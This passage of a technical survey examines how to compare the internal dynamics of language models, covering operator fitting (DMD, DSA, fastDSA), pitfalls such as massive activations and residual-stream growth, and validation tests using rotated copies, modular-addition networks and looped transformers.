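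An operator fitted without the tokens as inputs also captures the persistence of the text, so DSD could fall just because the model starts to write more repetitive answers. To check this, an experimenter could run the same saved texts through the model at each stage of training. A fall in DSD on these fixed texts would have to come from a change in the model. If DSD fell only on texts the model wrote itself, the change in the writing could explain it.

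### Five ways of writing with one model

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, unintentionally show how much the text matters. They recorded GPT-2-medium's activations as it wrote 256 tokens, 15 times under each of five conditions. Their index averages two measures from neuroscience: how close the long-range correlations in the activations are to a value typical of waking brains, and how much the coordination between activations varies over time. Both measures are relative to their average over all 75 recordings, so an index of 0 is average.

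| Condition | Index |
|---|---|
| Prompts that call for reasoning | 0.411 |
| The same prompts, with random noise in the weights of the last four layers | 0.191 |
| The same prompts, with 12 of 16 attention heads removed in the last four layers | 0.167 |
| The same prompts at temperature 2.5 | −0.194 |
| Prompts that ask for repetition | −0.575 |

Ugail and Howard read this as evidence that reasoning has more organised dynamics than the other conditions. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, the index for reasoning was significantly higher than for only one other condition, high-temperature sampling.

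The reported statistics also contradict each other. The means and standard errors imply a t-value of about 7.9 for the comparison between reasoning and repetition, but the paper gives 2.48. They also imply an F-statistic of about 23 for the overall test of differences between the conditions, but the paper gives 3.75. Until someone resolves this, readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

The recordings come from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 of the model's 24. The damage was in the last four blocks, which can affect earlier ones only through the tokens that the model writes. The recorded blocks therefore had identical weights in all five conditions. Whatever the correct statistics are, every difference between conditions came from the prompt or the generated text, not from a change in the rule that the recorded blocks follow. Ugail and Howard acknowledge this for the damaged models, where they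 describe the effects as "propagated" and recommend recording the damaged blocks as well. Two different language models might likewise score differently on this index because they had written different texts.

Differences in the dynamics of text can still help classify it. In *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, Akrout and Wilson (2026) fit one operator to the embeddings of correct responses and another to those of hallucinated ones, then classify a new response by which operator predicts it better. They prove that two systems can have nearly the same distribution of states but very different dynamics. For instance, x(t+1) = ax(t) + noise has a variance of 1 for any a between −1 and 1 if the noise has variance 1 − a², so only the order of the states reveals a. For stable linear systems with Gaussian noise, their classifier's error rate falls exponentially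 with the length of the response. The same approach might distinguish texts by two language models, but it would identify differences in their writing without showing how each model produced it.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

The loop is simpler if each step produces a whole text instead of a token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In each round, the model receives only the same instruction and the latest text, so that text is a complete state. The rule stays the same, the state doesn't have to grow, and similar texts can recur.

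The paraphrases soon began to alternate between two groups of similar texts. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier, counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Their score is 1 minus the average distance, scaled so that identical texts score 1. For English sentences, it ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that stopped changing the text would also score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove a cycle. But texts two rounds apart were more alike than texts one round apart, which is the evidence for alternation.

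The theorem about greedy decoding doesn't explain these cycles. The models sampled their paraphrases, and the alternation appeared within 15 rounds, far sooner than any counting argument requires. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the task being reversible. If B is a likely paraphrase of A, then A is often a likely paraphrase of B. As the rounds went on, each text became easier to predict from the next one as well as from the previous one. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, gave similar results, with scores between 0.65 and 0.87. (In translation, some alternation is inevitable because the language changes every round.)

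One variation supports this explanation. When the prompt also included the previous paraphrase and required an output different from both texts, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three. The most likely text that the instruction still allowed was now the one from three rounds back.

The cycles were hard to break. They persisted at higher temperatures until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words lowered it to 0.62. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar and syntax reduced it from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33, about half the usual distance between a text and its direct paraphrase.

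The most interesting test for comparing models switched between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from round to round, and the two-step cycle persisted. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama-3-8B as the rounds went on. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cycles reflect preferences that many models share. A more direct comparison would run each model alone from the same sentence and measure whether the models settle on the same pair of texts, though this would compare only the text they write.

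## Fitting the rule when states have thousands of dimensions

A single text seldom contains enough data to determine a fitted operator. One prompt passing through a 36-layer model with 2,048 numbers per stream gives 36 transitions. A full operator has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million unknowns. Each transition gives one equation for each coordinate of the next state, so the prompt gives 73,728 equations, fewer than 2 per cent of the number of unknowns. With so few equations, infinitely many matrices can solve the problem, as *Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Koopman Theory* (2022) points out.

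*On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2013) gives the condition for a perfect fit. Let the columns of X be the states and the columns of Y their successors. Some matrix A satisfies AX = Y if and only if, whenever a weighted sum of X's columns is zero, the sum of Y's columns with the same weights is also zero. If the states are linearly independent, a weighted sum of X's columns is zero only when every weight is zero, so a perfect fit exists whatever the successors are.

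DMD picks the solution matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm. *Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2019) shows that this matrix can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than the rank of the data. At least 2,012 of its 2,048 eigenvalues are therefore zero.

The other 36 eigenvalues can look meaningful even when there are no dynamics. Suppose the 37 recorded states are independent random vectors of length 1. The product of the 36 eigenvalues equals, apart from sign, the weight of the first state in the best prediction of the last, which is typically about 0.02. A typical eigenvalue therefore has size 0.90, the 36th root of 0.02, as if the activity faded by a tenth at every layer. Another 37 random vectors would give much the same result, so two networks that produced only noise would appear to share their dynamics.

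Adding delays makes the shortage worse. Stacking ten successive streams raises the dimension to 20,480, and the full matrix then takes about 3.4 GB in double precision. The 37 states yield only 28 stacked vectors, which give 27 transitions.

Reducing the data to r directions before the fit, as DSA does, avoids building the large matrix. This saves memory but does not add data.

### Pooling prompts and reducing the rank

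Running more prompts adds transitions, but fitting a full matrix takes a great many. Kayal and Dashti used 3,600 transitions for each of their rank-100 fits. With that many, a full 2,048-dimensional fit would explain about 57 per cent of the variance (2,048/3,600) even if the successor states were pure noise. A fit with 100 directions would explain about 3 per cent. These percentages assume independent samples, but transitions from the same prompt are related, so the real risk of overfitting is higher.

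Pooling can hide a difference that appears on only a few prompts. It can also create one if the models split the same texts into different numbers of tokens, because some kinds of text then count for more in one fit than in the other.

Reducing the rank keeps the directions in which the states vary most, but the models may differ in other directions. (If the experimenter subtracts the mean first, this is the same as projecting on principal components.) Suppose a state consists of two independent numbers, of which the first shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step and the second to 0.5. If the first varies much more, a rank-1 fit returns 0.9. A model with the same first number but a second that shrinks to 0.1 also gives 0.9, so the fit misses the difference. A copy of the original model that stores its second number at 100 times the scale can give 0.5, which makes two copies of the same system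 look different. Whitening doesn't help because it comes after the choice of directions.

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen kept only 64 of the attention input's 4,096 directions because, they report, using all of them would have left about 1.5 samples per parameter for Qwen3-8B-Base. They support this reduction with an effective rank of 10.8, which is the total variance divided by the variance of the strongest direction. But this shows only that the strongest direction holds about 9 per cent of the variance, and the top 64 could hold anywhere from 11 per cent to all of it.

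### Kernels and learned observables

Kernel DMD uses a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two states, to avoid computing its many nonlinear observables individually. Its tables grow with the number of samples rather than the width of the stream, so 3,600 samples need about 0.1 GB and 100,000 need 80 GB. Many kernels have a setting for how close two states must be to count as similar. If one model's stream vectors are ten times as long as the other's, using the same setting for both can make all of that model's states look unrelated, which creates an apparent difference between the models.

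Kernels can also defeat the residual check that KoopSTD uses to discard spurious modes, because a fit with that many observables can reproduce the data exactly. *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Colbrook, 2024) offers an alternative to computing the residuals on separate data. For ordinary DMD, the method applies the fitted matrix to each candidate mode and measures how far the result is from the mode times its eigenvalue. In the example with random vectors, the usual residuals are all zero, but this measure would be about 0.4. Colbrook demonstrated the method on fluid flows.

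Experimenters can also learn the observables from data, as ReLaX does with its 50 observables. But observables can be easy to predict because they contain little information. Ones that barely vary, for example, fit the rule "no change" almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoder features have a milder form of this problem because most of them are zero most of the time. Dhor and Chen initially measured a smaller prediction error for these features in GPT-2 small (0.287) than for principal components with Fourier features (0.301). Whitening reversed this order and produced the much larger autoencoder errors described earlier.

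Dhor and Chen also trained autoencoders with a penalty that favoured features whose next values a linear rule could predict. This made the eigenvalues more reproducible, cutting the split-half distance between spectra by 41 per cent, but it made the learned observables themselves less reproducible. The average similarity between features from different training seeds fell from 0.526 to 0.428.

Even fixed observables may not work equally well in both models. Dhor and Chen set the scale of their Fourier features for streams of up to 2,304 numbers and kept it for Qwen's 4,096. At layer 26 of Qwen, the split-half distance was 0.145, compared with 0.017 to 0.056 at the other layers and models they tested. A comparison at that layer would partly measure how poorly the observables work there.

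### What fastDSA speeds up

Once each model has an operator, DSA must still search for the best rotation between them. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, revised in April 2026, replaces this search and automates the choice of rank. Its method, fastDSA, measures how strongly the data vary in each direction and discards directions below a threshold based on the median. This assumes that the median direction contains mostly noise. It then uses the larger of the two systems' ranks for both, because in tests on the Lorenz system, discarding real directions increased the error much more than keeping a few extra ones.

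The noise assumption fits language models poorly because their activations have no measurement noise. According to the paper, the threshold can then be too low, so the method keeps too many directions. On simulated ring networks, the method gave ranks of 156 and 174 for the two cleanest recordings and 68 and 29 for the noisier ones.

For the alignment, the original DSA makes the matrix C exactly orthogonal after every step of the search. FastDSA offers three alternatives:

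- **Penalty:** C can depart from orthogonality at a cost, and the software corrects it at the end.
- **Riemannian:** the search moves only through orthogonal matrices.
- **Landing:** C can drift slightly while a correction keeps pulling it back.

The researchers tested these methods on pairs of matrices from 2 × 2 to 256 × 256. One matrix in each pair was a rotated copy of the other, so the distance should have been zero. Landing found a distance below 0.001 more often than DSA, and in less time. The penalty and Riemannian versions quickly became unreliable as the matrices grew beyond 2 × 2, and the Riemannian version was slower than DSA on large matrices. The paper recommends Landing for most uses.

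However, all the test matrices were symmetric, so they described systems without rotation, whereas about 98 per cent of the Jacobian eigenvalues that Fernando and Guitchounts found in language models were complex. The penalty version also turns any reflection into a rotation in its final step, so it would give the mirror-image spirals from the first section a distance of 1.27 instead of 0.

On ring networks of 100 to 250 neurons, fastDSA detected changes in the dynamics about as well as DSA and was roughly 15 times faster. Elsewhere the paper reports speed-ups of about 100 and 150 times, so 15 is the safer figure. None of the tests used transformers.

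The computation needed for the alignment depends on the rank, not the width of the stream. After reduction to 100 directions, a language model's operator is well within the tested sizes. However, FastDSA doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to fit that operator, and it leaves the choice of delays to the user. On 1,000 steps of Lorenz data, the most accurate selection method gave 99 delays. For streams of 2,048 numbers, stacking that many delays would produce vectors with more than 200,000 entries.

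### Models of different width and depth

DSA needs matrices of equal size, so two models of different width must first be reduced to a common rank. This discards everything outside the chosen directions, and one model may lose more than the other. One hundred directions are 13 per cent of all directions in GPT-2 small but 2.4 per cent in a model of width 4,096. Keeping the same share of the variance in both models avoids this imbalance but usually gives unequal ranks.

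Comparing only the eigenvalues, using a Wasserstein distance, works even when the two matrices differ in size. But this ignores the angles between eigenvectors, so it misses the transient growth that distinguished M from A₁ in the first section.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* tries to illustrate this loss with two simulated systems that have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. FastDSA separated them, while a comparison of eigenvalues did so poorly. But the example doesn't illustrate the loss, because both systems follow symmetric matrices near their resting points. Symmetric matrices with the same eigenvalues are always rotated copies of each other, so their orthogonal distance is 0. FastDSA probably separated the systems by their nonlinear terms, which also differ.

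For models of different depth, Dhor and Chen match layers by relative depth, so layer 18 of 36 corresponds to layer 6 of 12. This matching discards the rate of change per layer. If each model applied a single rule at every layer, an eigenvalue of 0.9 in the deeper model would correspond to 0.9³, or about 0.73, in the shallower one. Because the rules differ between layers, an experimenter would have to multiply the matrices of three successive layers, and the errors in those matrices would combine.

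Matching by relative depth also assumes that both models reach the same stage of the computation at the same fraction of their depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, updates become much smaller relative to the residual stream near the middle layer and stay small until the last few layers. Well over half of the computation may therefore happen before the halfway layer. Comparing each layer with several layers of the other model avoids the assumption, but the extra comparisons make a chance match more likely.

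### A few very large activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the stream take enormous values on a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in LLaMA2-13B at coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first word token. In LLaMA2-7B they occur at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and can also appear on full stops and line breaks.

Least squares gives the largest activations enormous weight. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), they reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The square of 8,000 is 64 million, which is roughly the sum of squares over 31,000 ordinary streams that each have 2,048 entries of about 1.

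When token positions are the time axis, a single large value can reverse the result. Suppose the state is 1,000 at the first token and 1 at each of the next 100. The best-fitting multiplier is 0.0011, which implies that the state shrinks to almost nothing at every step, even though the multiplier would be 1, meaning no decay, if the first token were left out.

With layers as the time axis, the large values make a fit look better than it is. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they stay nearly constant through most middle layers, so a rule of "no change" predicts them well. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their abrupt start to one coordinate of the input to a particular feedforward network. When that coordinate passes a certain level, the network's output approaches a quadratic function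 of its input, which a linear fit to the raw stream can't reproduce.

These activations also distort the choice of rank. In the middle layers of models that have them, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90 per cent of the variance. In models without them, explaining as much takes hundreds of components. An experimenter who keeps enough directions to explain half the variance may therefore use rank 1 for one model and rank 200 for another, mostly because of a few tokens.

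The simplest remedy is to leave out the affected tokens or subtract their average separately. The model needs the large values this removes, since setting them to zero badly damages its performance. But replacing them with their average does little harm, so their variation from text to text seems to matter little. It is best to report results both with and without these tokens.

### Streams that grow with depth

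The length of the residual stream usually increases from layer to layer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that it commonly grows by several orders of magnitude between the first and last layers. The rate of growth depends on the size and direction of each layer's update. If 36 layers each add a vector of length 1, the total has a length of about 6 when the vectors are unrelated and 36 when they all point the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that growth from updates pointing the same way occurs early in training.

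The stream's length can also grow exponentially, as Ferrando and colleagues note for several models. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers an explanation. To overwrite what earlier layers wrote, a layer has to add a vector about as long as the whole stream. If every layer added such a vector at right angles to the stream, the stream's length would grow by 41 per cent per layer and reach about 260,000 times its original value after 36 layers.

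Fitting each layer separately keeps the long streams of later layers from dominating the fit, but the growth still affects the eigenvalues.

Dividing each layer's streams by their average length removes the growth but changes what the eigenvalues mean. In GPT-2 small, Dhor and Chen measured growth of 11 per cent per layer. After rescaling, a component that the skip connection carries forward unchanged has an eigenvalue of 1/1.11, or 0.90, and appears to decay. This description is defensible because normalisation gives a constant component less and less influence as the stream grows. However, the growth rate is not constant. Dhor and Chen also report that the stream grew 4.3-fold over the layers they analysed, which would take 14 layers at 11 per cent, but GPT-2 small has only 12.

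The choice of whether to rescale matters most when one model's streams grow in length across layers and the other's don't. *LayerRoPE* describes newer designs that keep the length bounded by changing how the stream accumulates the layers' outputs. Suppose a component has an eigenvalue of 1.1 in a model whose streams grow by 10 per cent per layer, and an eigenvalue of 1 in a model whose streams stay the same length. These eigenvalues differ by 0.1, but after rescaling both are 1.

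## Checking the comparison on cases with known answers

A distance of 0.3 between two language models means little until the experimenter has run the same procedure on networks whose relationship is known. Each test in the table should use the same layers, number of delays, rank and amount of text as the real comparison, because changing any of these can change the distances.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure would suggest |
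|---|---|---|
| A model and its rotated copy | Distance near 0 | The procedure depends on the choice of coordinates, or the search for the best rotation stopped too early |
| One model on two samples of similar text | Small distance, which gives the noise level | Too little data |
| Copies trained from different seeds | Smaller distances than between unrelated models | The distance responds to incidental details, or the copies really do differ |
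| Networks that solve a task in different ways | Larger distances than between copies | The comparison misses differences in computation |
| Steps paired at random | Poor predictions, and no remaining difference between models | The result comes from where the states lie, not how they move |
| Layers in random order | A worse match than in the true order | The comparison makes no use of depth |
| Untrained weights | A different result from trained weights | The architecture or the text produces the result |
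| Static comparison of the same recordings | A weaker result | The dynamics add nothing |

### A rotated copy

A rotated copy of a model has residual stream Qh wherever the original has h, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. To build the copy, we multiply every embedding and layer output by Q, and we replace every matrix V that reads the stream, including the unembedding matrix, with VQᵀ. Since VQᵀQh = Vh, each layer receives the same queries, keys, values and feedforward inputs as in the original, and the copy gives the same output.

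Normalisation complicates this because it comes between the stream and the matrices that read it. The newer form, RMSNorm, divides the stream by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change, but then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which does depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and the gains are 2 and 1, then ignoring the division, applying the gains gives (6, 4), and a quarter turn takes that to (−4, 6). Rotating first gives (−4, 3), and applying the gains then gives (−8, 3). Multiplying the gains into the matrices that follow them and setting them to 1 before rotating fixes this. If the model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the copy needs two separate ones.

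The older form, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean, so its output doesn't change when the same number is added to every coordinate. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) uses this property in its analysis. A general rotation moves the direction of this change, (1, 1, …, 1). One can either choose a Q that leaves the direction in place, or subtract the mean from everything the original writes to its stream and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which does the same thing when the mean is already zero. For the second option, LayerNorm's learned gains and offsets first have to move into the layers that follow. Any Q then works, and the comparison should use this centred version of the original.

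The comparison should start with a check that the original model and its rotated copy give the same next-token probabilities, apart from rounding. DSA should then find a distance near zero, because it searches over this kind of rotation. Passing this test is weak evidence that the method can compare different models, but failing it reveals mistakes in the procedure. For example, removing the two coordinates that hold LLaMA2-7B's massive activations works only in the original, because rotation spreads those values over all the coordinates. Rescaling each coordinate separately causes a similar failure. The test should also be run with a reflection as Q, because software that searches only rotations would miss the match.

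A second copy tests whether the comparison is sensitive to scale. LayerNorm gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), apart from a tiny difference caused by the constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying everything written to the stream by 10 therefore leaves the model's function almost unchanged. Kernel DMD with a fixed setting for similarity could still give a large distance between the copy and the original.

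The test with two samples of text gives the split-half distance. It is also useful to run one model on different kinds of text, such as news and computer code. If these two recordings are as far apart as those of two models run on the same news, the distance between the models describes only how they differ on news.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition once seemed to offer an ideal pair of networks that a comparison should find different. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. The networks placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face.

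In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplying their coordinates, as in the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees, and their midpoint is at 60 degrees. The midpoint of 7 and 9 is in the opposite direction, at 240 degrees. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all pairs with this sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

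Let w be the angle between successive numbers on a circle. The scores for a possible answer c are then

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza network less confident when a and b are far apart. Zhong and colleagues measured this with distance irrelevance, which is low when the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for a network with constant attention, which they classified as a pizza, and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention, which they classified as a clock. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input. The responses to the two inputs were on average 99 per cent similar in the first network and 33 per cent similar in the second.

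Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They downloaded the same two networks and examined the inputs to the first nonlinear function after attention. In both networks, groups of neurons tuned to the same circle produced a filled disc, the shape expected from the pizza algorithm. The two architectures also had very similar distributions of neuron tuning across hundreds of newly trained networks. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, conclude that both approximate a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, despite differences at a lower level.

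The two sides measured different things, so both results can be correct. The networks may form the same shape at one stage and still respond differently to changes in their inputs. But this leaves no agreed answer to check a dynamics-based comparison against. A large distance between a clock and a pizza would be consistent with Zhong and colleagues' measurements, and a small one would be consistent with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues'.

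Two simpler networks in the later study, both without attention, give a clearer contrast. The one that adds the embeddings of the two numbers produces a disc, with over 99 per cent of the variance in two principal components. The one that places the embeddings side by side produces a torus, the surface of a ring, with about 25 per cent of the variance in each of four components. A comparison limited to two directions would discard half of the torus's variance and might miss the difference.

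A more basic problem with all the one-layer networks is that each of the 3,481 possible input pairs gives only one transition, from the layer's input to its output, which is not enough to form a trajectory. The deeper transformers that Li and colleagues trained to track rearrangements are better suited to testing dynamics along depth. The distance between two runs should be larger on average when one learned the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one than when both learned the same algorithm.

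### Removing the dynamics

Shuffling the pairing of steps keeps all the recorded states but gives each one a randomly chosen successor. This leaves the distribution of states unchanged but removes the rule linking each state to the next. If two models still differ as much as before, the comparison is measuring the distribution rather than the rule.

To test a claim that two models are similar, we should shuffle only one of them, because shuffling both makes any two models look alike. For example, if the states of the spiral A₁ and the straight contraction A₃ from the first section have a mean of zero, shuffling both shrinks their fitted matrices to roughly zero, and the distance between them falls from 0.66 to about 0. The distance between A₁ and a shuffled version of itself is about 1.27, the size of A₁, so a convincing match to A₁ should have a distance well below that.

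When layers are the time axis, there are two ways to choose the random successor. Taking it from the next layer for a different prompt preserves the average change at each layer, while taking it from any layer removes that average too. If a match remains after the first shuffle but not the second, it comes from changes common to all prompts, such as growth of the residual stream.

Shuffling layer order also requires care, because a single fit to all layers, like Kayal and Dashti's, gives the same matrix if the transitions are only listed in a different order. The test has to reorder the states, so that layer 20 might follow layer 3. If each layer has its own fit, the test can instead compare each layer with a randomly chosen layer of the other model. If these random pairs match as closely as the pairs matched by depth, the original match does not show that the models do similar things at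 similar depths.

Testing a model with untrained weights shows how much of a result the architecture can produce without learning. Fernando and Guitchounts call OLMo's initial checkpoint an "architectural null" because it differs from the trained model only in its weights. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested 12-layer looped transformers with random weights. With most types of normalisation, the models settled to resting states only when they received the original input again on every pass. If two trained models both settle, the cause may therefore be a shared design rather than something they learned.

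Guilhot and colleagues compared DSA with two static measures, CKA and Procrustes, on the same recordings. They pretrained recurrent networks on all, some or none of the simpler tasks that make up a larger task, then trained them on the larger task. Earlier work predicted that networks pretrained on more of the simpler tasks would more closely resemble networks trained freely on the whole task. With 72 networks in each group, DSA found this order, but CKA and Procrustes did not. DSA distances also predicted differences in accuracy, although they explained only 12 per cent of the variation.

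### Looped transformers as known systems

Looped models are the best transformers for calibrating these methods, because each pass applies the same rule, the text stays fixed, and the experimenter can run as many passes as the fit requires. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), the complete state is all the tokens' streams plus the keys and values written on the latest pass. The experimenter can also compute the Jacobian at a resting state and check whether an operator fitted to small disturbances has the same eigenvalues.

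For some models, one of these eigenvalues is known in advance. In Buehlmaier's simplest models, each pass keeps a fraction ρ of the previous state and adds the output of a block that uses LayerNorm. Adding the same number to every coordinate of the state doesn't affect the block's output, so each pass multiplies this change by ρ, which is therefore an eigenvalue of the Jacobian. If ρ = 0.5, for example, a disturbance of 8 in every coordinate becomes 4, then 2, then 1. If the fitted operator lacks this eigenvalue, the recordings may not have varied in the direction where all coordinates change equally, or the reduction in rank may have discarded that direction.

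A nonzero resting state can badly distort a fit. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 2. Starting from 0, the state moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and on towards 4. Over 100 steps, the multiplier that best predicts each raw value from the previous one is 1.003, which suggests slow growth. Subtracting the resting state, 4, before fitting gives the correct rate of 0.5. In a language model, each token can have its own resting state, so subtracting one average for the whole text isn't enough.

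*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes Huginn, a recurrent-depth model that starts from a random state and repeats a block of layers. Geiping and colleagues ran it for 128 passes and plotted the paths of selected tokens. Many paths settled to a fixed point, some orbited, and others, which they call "sliders", drifted steadily in one direction. The same kinds of path appeared from different random starting states, so two runs of one model on the same text from different starting states are another pair that should match.

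Orbits and sliders are rare. On a set of school mathematics problems, Blayney and colleagues found that 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to settle to a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14 per cent when they added the long description of an AI persona that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. Replacing that description with the same number of filler tokens gave 0.05 per cent, so its length alone doesn't explain the increase. Blayney and colleagues chose the classification thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether an orbit helps the model compute or is just a slowly fading leftover.

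The number of informative steps also varies between tokens. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* reports that Huginn's tokens settle after different numbers of passes, and that this number has a correlation of only 0.14 with a token's position. After a token has settled, further passes add nearly identical pairs of states and almost no information about how it settled.

Of the three other models Blayney and colleagues studied, a version of Llama converted into a looped model and one called Parcae settled quickly, like Huginn. The third, Ouro, kept drifting over 128 passes even though its steps became smaller. Shrinking steps don't guarantee settling. A number that increases by 1/n on pass n takes ever smaller steps, but it still gains about 0.69 between passes 100 and 200 and grows without limit. A comparison of dynamics should separate Ouro from Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama.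 One-step prediction error may not, because predicting no change works well for both a settled state and a slow drift.

The result also depends on how often the state is recorded. In the models that settle, each layer inside the loop reaches its own resting state, so the stream keeps moving through the same cycle of states within each pass. If the loop has four layers and the experimenter records the state after each one, a fit to the settled states would typically have eigenvalues 1, i, −1 and −i, whatever the layers do. Two models could then match just because their loops have the same number of layers. Recording once per pass avoids this.

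Looped models are also useful for testing methods designed for ordinary transformers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) treats each pass as a further set of layers, so one analysis covers Huginn, Ouro and an ordinary 64-layer Qwen model. An experimenter could treat the passes the same way, make a separate linear fit for each layer, and check whether the fits reveal the repetition. Fits for the same layer may differ between passes, because a nonlinear rule has different linear approximations in different regions. The variation between passes would show how much the fits can change while the weights stay the same.

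### Models with designed differences

Experimenters can also build looped models that differ in a known way. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with the retained fraction fixed at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The eigenvalues of the full Jacobian give a better expected order for a dynamics-based comparison than these settings do, because the rest of the block can partly compensate for changes in the retained fraction. Buehlmaier found that the rest of the block became less sensitive at its resting state as the retained fraction rose.

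*Rotate the Loop* (2026) describes how conformal and diagonal matrices differ in their effect on the direction of states. A conformal matrix rotates or reflects all states and scales them by the same amount, whereas a diagonal matrix can shrink some coordinates faster than others. For example, a diagonal matrix with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 takes the state (1, 1) to about (0.59, 0.03) after five steps, so it points nearly along the first axis. A conformal matrix never draws states towards one direction, even if it shrinks them at a similar rate. Loops built with these two kinds of matrix should therefore differ, although the nonlinear part of each block may weaken the difference.

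Comparing models only by their settled behaviour can miss the computation altogether. Buehlmaier trained a model on a task that required copying information over several passes. The model answered correctly only within a few passes of the number used in training, and the answer was no longer available once it had settled. Two such models could settle in the same way after solving the task differently.

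### When training seeds produce different dynamics

Retrained copies are useful for measuring ordinary variation, but their dynamics can differ. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny looped transformers to decide whether evidence was positive or negative and, in some trials, to remember the decision after the evidence disappeared. With one training setting, all ten networks, each trained from a different random seed, reached an accuracy of 1.000.

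Kim then increased the evidence against one decision and followed the resting state that represented that decision. In five networks, this state merged with an unstable one and disappeared, a change known as a fold. In one network, it persisted but became unstable, and nearby states began to circle without settling. In another, it remained stable throughout the tested range. The other three networks started with only one stable state.

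These results make it more plausible that the Pythia copies in Dhor and Chen's test really had different dynamics. Plotting all the distances between seeds is therefore better than reporting only their average, since separate clusters could indicate different solutions.

A recording made at rest can also fail to distinguish Kim's fold networks from those that began to circle, because their Jacobians contained overlapping amounts of rotation at rest. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the evidence until their behaviour changed. In the circling network of the ten-seed test, the critical eigenvalues were about 0.989 ± 0.150i, or one turn every 42 passes, whereas at a fold the critical eigenvalue reaches 1 without any rotation.

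The folds also provide a numerical check. As the evidence approaches the critical level, the gap between the largest eigenvalue and 1 should shrink with the square root of the remaining distance. Kim measured an exponent of 0.5004 ± 0.0019 across seven networks, compared with the predicted 0.5. A fitted operator should reproduce this square-root scaling.

### Recurrence along a text

State-space models carry a state from one token to the next, so they allow similar checks with token position as the time axis. The simplest case is the linear recurrent unit that Ostrow and colleagues trained on the Lorenz system, because its weights include the matrix that advances its state. The eigenvalues of a fitted state rule can be checked directly against that matrix's eigenvalues.

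The parity task provides another check. *Rotate the Loop* cites a theorem that a linear recurrent network can't track parity over texts of arbitrary length if all the eigenvalues of its state rule are real and nonnegative. If a network does track parity at arbitrary length, a fit that finds only such eigenvalues must have missed something. As in the earlier parity example, the fit should allow a separate matrix for each token.

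Guilhot and colleagues applied DSA to Mamba, a state-space model in which the tokens help determine how the state changes. They used the same tasks as for their recurrent networks and trained 64 models per group. Most of the trained groups looked much like the untrained one. The clear exception was the group that could change only its input weights. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba's initial dynamics were already rich enough for these simple tasks, so training mainly changed how later layers read the state.

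The result could also be a failed null test. DSA did not receive the inputs, and all the networks responded to the same kind of task, so the input may have made trained and untrained models look alike. InputDSA could help separate these explanations. Another way would be to train Mamba on a task that its untrained dynamics can't support and check whether its distance from the untrained models increases.

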